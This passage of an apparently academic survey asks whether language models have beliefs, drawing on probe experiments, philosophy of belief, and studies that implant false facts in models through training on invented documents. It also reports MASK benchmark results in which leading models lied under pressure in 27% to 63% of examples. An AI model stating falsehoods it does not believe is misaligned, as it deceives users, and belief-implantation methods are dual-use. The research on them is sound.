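Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on single attention heads of the model Mistral-7B that could detect both what was true in a story and what a character believed. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They gave the model the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk".

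Many attention heads carried information about what was true in the story. Probes could not detect what Noor believed from most heads, but they could do so with more than 80% accuracy from some in the middle layers, and a single head could carry both kinds of information. When the researchers pushed activations towards "Noor believes it but it is false", Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%. Random pushes had no effect. The targeted push also lowered accuracy on questions about characters who were not mistaken, from 95% to 85%.

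Zhu and colleagues describe the first kind of information as the model's own belief. But Noor and her pitcher are invented, so this information is about what is true in the story.

A truth probe might track what a writer or character believes instead of what is true, because its training examples rarely separate the two. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, its writer accepts it, and so would any character likely to mention it. Stories in which Noor sees the swap don't separate them either, because everything she believes about the milk is then true. Contrast-consistent search similarly found Alice's opinion of the film reviews instead of whether the reviews were positive.

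Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that a character would accept from those the character would reject. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe was probably not just detecting what Darwin would say. But many of the accepted falsehoods were discarded theories, while the rejected ones included invented events, so the second probe may have learned that difference instead. A more informative test would use one claim with two characters who disagree about it, such as Ptolemy and Copernicus on whether the Sun circles the Earth.

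### Implanting false facts

Researchers can try to give a model a false belief instead of asking it to play someone who has one. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this with Llama 3.3 70B: writing persuasive prompts, editing the weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring the fact up all the time.

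They measured depth of belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the fact in tasks where it mattered only indirectly. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Second, they tested whether the model kept the belief under pressure. They told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Third, they tested whether probes could distinguish the fact from ordinary knowledge.

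Direct editing did badly on most tests. Prompting worked well until someone challenged the model, which then often abandoned the claim. Training on documents usually survived the challenges, but its success depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result under pressure | Whether a strict probe could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Usually held | No |
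| A conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Two facts out of five |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Yes |
| A blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the model already found many of these claims plausible before the training. The gravity example is more revealing, because the trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. It seems to have learned to calculate with the law without fully accepting it.

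Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered simple questions much as the trained models did, but did poorly when asked to scrutinise its answers. This is good evidence that the trained models were not just pretending. Researchers can also use this test to tell belief from the novelist's supposition about Italy, because someone who is only supposing something can easily stop.

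The usual truth probes did not make this distinction. They classified most falsehoods as true whether the researchers had implanted them by training or only by prompting, even though the prompted model readily gave them up. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts hardly changed their probe's results. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this discrepancy. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for one particular fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a person and left the model to infer that person's beliefs. The experiments also used different layers and scoring methods. If the prompts are the explanation, a truth probe detects what the context presents as true, which may be only a supposition.

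The strict probe in the table came from an experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They searched for a single direction that separated truths from falsehoods on a subject left out of the probe's training. Finding such a direction does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The invented documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise, and the probe may have picked up on these.

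The documents worked about equally well whether they attributed the claims to well-known institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody. A person who cared whether the claims were true would presumably pay more attention to their source.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used the same kind of training to change what models believe about people. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on matched documents that described users of AI as helpful, exploitative, self-advancing or focused on the task. A truth direction from the original model scored each copy's own description as more true than the others, and the effect reversed, as it should, when the researchers negated the statements. The copies' stated beliefs also continued to differ after a message told them that their training had been false.

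These beliefs affected decisions in a game with money. Each model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times the amount and could send some back. After reading about ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, models trained on the exploitative description sent a person 8 cents on average. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide what to return. The training documents did not describe this game, so the models were applying what they had learned about people to a new situation. But their decisions did not always match their expectations. When the other player was an AI user with a generous record, the models trained on the helpful and exploitative descriptions both expected about $15 back if they sent everything, yet they sent about $8.60 and $3.70 respectively.

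### Lies and neutral answers

*The MASK Benchmark* treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. In each of 1,500 examples, one prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press release for an employer. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief and do not count its statement under pressure as a lie.

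Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but were not more honest. The method can distinguish honesty from accuracy because it tests honesty by comparing a model's statements with its own neutral answers, not with the facts. A model that consistently but wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not lie when it writes the same in a press release.

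The method assumes that pressure changes what the model states but not what it believes. To protect this assumption, the researchers left out prompts that claimed to present new evidence. But Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a persuasive prompt can change a probe's readings even when it presents no real evidence. So when a model contradicts itself across two conversations, it might sometimes have changed its mind, or at least what it supposes.

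The benchmark also assumes that the neutral answer comes from something more than another character. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the press officer and the helpful assistant are both roles, so a contradiction between them is no more a lie than an actor's lines are. The consistency checks do not answer this objection, because a well-played character is also consistent. The persona selection model is more favourable to the benchmark, because it allows that the Assistant can be lying if it is the one writing the press release. But if the prompt has replaced the Assistant with a press officer who believes the release, nobody in the conversation is lying.

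Intention is the weakest part of the measurement. The researchers wrote the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test whether the model had it. As a check, they asked GPT-4o after its answers whether it had lied, using prompts meant to take it out of its role. Its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But a model can recognise a false sentence in its own press release as easily as in anyone else's, so its report may show only that it classifies the sentence as false when asked. To find out what the model took to be true while writing, researchers would need evidence from its activations at that moment, and a probe that distinguishes what the model accepts from what the press officer it is playing would accept.

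## Which theories of belief allow a language model to believe

Suppose researchers built a probe that separated what a model accepts from what the character it is playing would accept. Whether the probe detected beliefs would still depend on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. On some theories, belief consists in what a whole system does, so no single activation could be a belief. On others, a belief is an inner state with a particular role, or a state that is defective whenever its content is false.

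Arguing from a model's knowledge to its beliefs doesn't avoid the choice between theories of belief, because showing that a model knows something is about as hard as showing that it has beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody can know something without believing it, so models have beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find this too simple, because people can learn from things that know nothing. For example, a walker can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though the snow has no knowledge of them. People could likewise learn where Paris is from a model that doesn't itself know.

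### Interpretationism

Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett held versions of the view that a person's beliefs are those she has on the best overall interpretation of her. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. If a woman leaves her own party for the kitchen, she may want coffee and believe there is some there, or she may want to avoid a guest she believes is in the living room. The interpreter can tell which only by observing more of her behaviour.

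If a woman believes that a guest is in the living room but he has gone home, the proposition she believes is false and she is mistaken. But nothing in her brain has to be false, because the belief belongs to her as a whole. Similarly, a language model could have a false belief without having a false activation.

Dennett compared beliefs to patterns in the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. A "glider" is a shape of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Predicting a grid of 200 by 200 cells for 400 steps, cell by cell, takes 40,000 × 400 = 16 million calculations. If the grid contains only a glider, we can predict at once that it will move 100 cells diagonally. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain that for Dennett a pattern is real if it can be described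 more efficiently than by recording every detail. On this view, a system has beliefs if attributing them makes its behaviour efficiently and reliably predictable.

By this standard, there is a good case that language models have some beliefs. If we assume a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, we can predict its answers to hundreds of questions without calculating anything with its weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider agents that write software to be striking new evidence. These agents divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code and what they want it to do.

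Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. One reason for doubt is that users set the agents' goals, and another is that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They think the most serious problem is instability. If a small change in wording produces a different answer, there may be no single set of beliefs and desires that fits the model's behaviour. They suggest in reply that each session may involve a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Alternatively, the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and some of its varying answers may be lies.

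The second reply needs independent evidence, since an interpreter who can always add a hidden wish to please can attribute almost any belief to a model. The neutral questions in *The MASK Benchmark* provide some of that evidence by testing whether a model answers consistently when it has no obvious reason to slant its answers.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think so much caution about attributing beliefs to language models is unnecessary. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), Cappelen and Dever start from people's everyday ability to recognise that someone has answered a question. They argue that models answer questions, and that answering makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so people are justified in attributing those to models too. However, an actor playing Aristotle can also answer questions, and her answers alone don't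 reveal what she believes.

Others worry that interpretationism counts too many systems as believers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers therefore uses the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers does not claim that this is what belief is. He accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

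Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and prefers to say that models predict and steer. But the reversal is often shallow, as it was for most of the historical characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments. An interpreter who considered the whole conversation might do better to attribute to the model its ordinary beliefs and a tendency to play the part it is given.

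### Dispositionalism and belief*

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. A man who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so, avoid buying them, feel revolted by them, and think less of a friend's taste when she wears a pair. Each tendency has exceptions. He may keep quiet if the friend is proud of her purchase, or wear a pair himself to repel an unwanted suitor.

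On this view, beliefs are like personality traits. Being an extravert consists in being sociable, not in having the brain state that explains the sociability. An alien with a completely different brain could therefore be an extravert, and it could likewise believe that plaid dungarees are hideous. As with interpretationism, the proposition believed is true or false, but no inner state needs to be true or false.

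Schwitzgebel gives a practical argument for defining belief by dispositions. Suppose Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but is built differently inside, merely "schmelieves" it. Because people mostly care about what their friends will do, feel and infer, they would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. That word would be more useful than "believe" in the narrow sense that excludes Jordan, and Schwitzgebel suspects that "believe" has had the broader meaning all along.

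The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. This machine is a difficulty for any theory of belief based only on behaviour, because it has the verbal dispositions of a believer but few people would say that it believes anything. Schwitzgebel can answer that it presumably lacks the right conscious experiences. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not tables of this kind, since they have a limited capacity to memorise text and can produce text that was not in their training data.

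Because Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern, he thinks a system without any could be at best an in-between case of a believer. To avoid waiting for a theory of consciousness, he defines "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

- it consistently outputs this when someone asks directly;
- it often outputs it when it is relevant to something else;
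- it rarely outputs a denial of it, or of its obvious consequences, or a claim not to know;
- it usually draws the conclusions that follow from it and its other beliefs*, where these matter to what it is writing;
- all this is fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found that models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. Yet he thought the models did well enough on common knowledge to count as believing*, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. Those models are now old, and the conditions apply to one proposition at a time, so newer models may believe* many more propositions.

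In the experiments on false facts, Slocum and colleagues' model used an inverse cube law of gravity, as the second condition requires, but it also called the law false, which counts against belief under the third. The model had only part of the pattern that makes up belief, so there is no need to decide whether it "really" believed the law.

Schwitzgebel expects people to start saying, without qualification, that machines have beliefs. If someone secretly moves a patient's pills and a nursing robot goes to the old drawer, he predicts that everyone will say the robot believes the pills are still there. His prediction is about how the word "belief" will change, and he does not claim that such a robot would have beliefs in the present sense.

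### Representationalism

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske held that beliefs are inner states of the believer. On representationalist views like theirs, someone believes that it is raining only if she has an inner state that represents that it is raining and plays the right part in her thinking and acting. That state can itself be true or false. To attribute beliefs to a language model, representationalists therefore need evidence from probes and interventions. Interpretationists can use such evidence at most as a guide to the model's behaviour.

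Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. The models' activations carry information about the world, affect the models' outputs, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have their roles because of a process of selection, namely training. As evidence that the activations mirror structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After a few examples that matched shades of red to the numbers computers use for colours, it could make similar matches for blues. Apparently its colour concepts already stood in roughly the right relations to each other, and it needed the examples only to link those concepts to the numbers.

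Goldstein and Levinstein are less certain whether models have dispositions to act, and they call the evidence inconclusive. A belief has to guide behaviour, so the instability of models' answers is a problem for representationalists too. Still, they expect representationalists to settle the question more easily, since researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model. They add that belief may require a model to tag some contents as true and use the tag in choosing its output, but they do not fully answer whether models do this. The requirement seems right, because a model could also represent rain when merely supposing that it is raining. Schouten and colleagues' interventions on premises suggest that models do something like this tagging, but the effects were small.

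The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests a different objection. She argues that people believe something only if they ought to give it up given strong evidence against it, and that people ought to do only what they can. A model's weights are normally fixed after training, so it may seem unable to give anything up. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does respond to evidence within a conversation, as its activations change. They concede that this might give a model occurrent beliefs, which are much like judgements, but not standing beliefs, which people keep even while asleep.

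### Truth as the standard for belief

Some philosophers define belief partly by what counts as a defect in it. If a woman falsely believes that she is a head chef, her belief is defective just because it is false, but if she only imagines being one, the falsehood is not a defect. Many philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a pre-trained model may represent the world, but argue that it has no beliefs. Like Williams, they hold that pre-training sets a standard only for predicting text, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, it would fully meet that standard. An accurate picture would not be a belief either, since it too would be judged by how well it predicted text, not by whether it was true. Hernandez Flowerman concludes more broadly that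 language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs if belief has a norm in either a strong sense or a merely constitutive one.

Hofweber and colleagues don't go so far. They think, again like Williams, that rewarding truthful answers can set a new standard. They think connecting the model to its surroundings with a camera can also set one, as can choosing the training text because it is true, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. They respond to the worry that raters reward only what they believe by saying that people's access to the world through perception raises similar questions.

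If truth is the standard for a model's beliefs, consistency matters too. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't has failed to meet a standard of rationality that doesn't apply to a toaster. A pre-trained model learns from texts that contradict each other, so its inconsistent answers may be a sign that it has learned them well. But a model that aims at truth fails if it holds two contradictory beliefs, because one of them must be false.

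Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief. They propose to measure a model's degree of belief in $p$ by asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and dissenting:

$$cr(p) = \frac{\text{assent}(p)}{\text{assent}(p) + \text{dissent}(p)}$$

If the model gives "yes" and its equivalents a total probability of 0.7, "no" and its equivalents 0.1, and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, its degree of belief is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. They then apply an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.7 that it is raining and 0.6 that it is not. Its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances from 1 for the truth and 0 for the falsehood:

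| Degrees of belief (rain, no rain) | Inaccuracy if it is raining | Inaccuracy if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whatever the weather turns out to be. A system that aims at truth, unlike one that only predicts text, therefore has a reason to obey the laws of probability.

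The measure is less convincing than the argument. Hofweber and colleagues say that it fails for a model that can lie. It also depends on what text is likely to follow the question, which may have little to do with what the model takes to be true if the question appears in, say, a flat-earth pamphlet. The same group later trained a model from scratch on text whose inconsistency they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, which they took as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a model that was only predicting its training text would have shown the same pattern.

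In *Belief and Judgment*, Eric Marcus argues for a stronger requirement, that to believe a proposition is to represent it as what one *should* represent as true. He calls the clearest cases of this judgements. He thinks contradictory judgements are impossible, not just irrational, because nobody can clearly and distinctly represent both a proposition and its contrary as true at once. He also thinks it must make sense to ask "Why?" about a belief.

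Training a model for truthfulness would not be enough to meet this demand. A parrot that got a nut only for true sentences would be subject to a standard of truth, but it wouldn't regard its sentences as ones it should hold true. A model can write out reasons for its answer when asked, but these are weak evidence that it holds itself to any standard. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logic of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right, and that training on nonsensical reasoning can even improve performance.

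The obvious objection to Marcus, which he answers at length, is that animals and infants have beliefs. A dog waiting by the door seems to believe that its owner is coming, but it probably has no view about what it should represent as true. Even if Marcus is right, his theory is about who can judge and believe. It does not support the old thesis that a proposition is neither true nor false until somebody judges it.

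| Theory | What is true or false | Relevant evidence | Result for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The proposition that the best interpretation assigns | Behaviour in many situations | Beliefs, where behaviour is stable enough |
| Dispositionalism | The proposition that the pattern of responses concerns | Behaviour, inferences and conscious experience | Belief* in common knowledge; full belief only with consciousness |
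| Representationalism | An inner state | Probes, interventions and the guidance of action | Representations probably; beliefs undecided |
| Truth as a standard | An inner state, defective if false | What training selected the state for | Not after pre-training alone; possibly after training for truthfulness |
| Marcus's view | A proposition represented as what one should represent as true | Whether the system holds itself to that standard | No good evidence yet |

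### The objection from next-token prediction

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Many sceptics go further and argue from how developers train the models:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all that it does.
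3. A system that only predicts tokens believes nothing.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because chatbots receive further training and because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy.

Training can reward a result without determining how a model produces it. For example, researchers trained a small model to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it began to get new sums right too, by a method that amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and turning from one to the next. Training had rewarded only right answers, which the model could produce for the training sums by either memorising or calculating.

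Predicting text can similarly require keeping track of things that the text never mentions. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins and writes down how it lands. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 20%. After two heads, the probability that she is using coin A is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.85} \approx 0.95,$$

so the best forecast for another head is about 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87. A program can make such forecasts only if it keeps track of which coin is likely, or of something equivalent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on the outputs of more complicated hidden processes. The probabilities of the hidden states turned up in the models' activations, arranged as the mathematics predicts.

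This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a text predictor cannot represent the world, but not to Hofweber and colleagues. They can accept that the program represents the coin and still deny that it has a belief about the coin, because the representation serves only to improve the forecasts. The next-token objection is therefore serious for pre-trained models if belief must aim at truth. It has little force on interpretationist and dispositionalist theories, for which the purpose of training doesn't matter.

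### Who the believer would be

People have written to Chalmers about beings with names like "Aura", which they think have emerged from their conversations with a chatbot and have their own beliefs and projects. Congdon reports that Chalmers considers four candidates for what these people are talking to. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights, but this is only a set of numbers until a computer runs it. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but it serves many users at once, and one conversation may move between several machines. The third is a "virtual instance", a single running copy of the model that different machines keep going. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from page to page although no single computer contains it. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still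 seems to be talking to the same partner.

Chalmers therefore prefers the "thread", a series of running instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. The conversation connects the instances much as memories connect a person to her earlier self.

Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner a chatbot user seems to talk to is an illusion. Ten replies in a conversation may come from ten different data centres, connected only by a written record. He compares this to a patient whose new doctor has read the old doctor's notes. Keeling and Street answer that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors, and that if the second doctor had all the first's memories and dispositions, we could reasonably regard her as continuing the first doctor's mental life.

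Keeling and Street would attribute beliefs to the character, which they locate in the exchange between user and model, not inside any machine. They compare this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps predict the game, but these characters have no minds, because the players' minds explain everything more simply. Keeling and Street think conversations with a model have no such simpler explanation, though they argue only that this is plausible if interpretationism is true.

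Their comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. When a character drops its errors as readily as Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin did, the simplest explanation may be that a model with ordinary beliefs is playing a part, as Roberta does. A character would have a better claim to beliefs of its own if it kept its opinions under pressure and acted on them in new tasks.

Treating a thread as the believer also raises problems. Congdon expects that two models could take turns writing single tokens and still produce a coherent reply. It would then be unclear what makes the series one believer. And if a user tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, the thread continues, but her conversational partner seems to be gone.

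The best candidate for the believer may depend on the belief. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków after a model's training had ended, every new conversation would start out treating Warsaw as the capital, because that answer comes from the weights they all share. If one user reports the move and the model accepts it, only her thread then treats Kraków as the capital. If she asks it to play a traveller who has missed the news, the traveller will say "Warsaw". The thread has not made a mistake, since it will presumably answer "Kraków" again when the role-play ends. Someone is mistaken only if the traveller counts as a believer, and the thread's own belief and its instructions explain everything the traveller has done so far.
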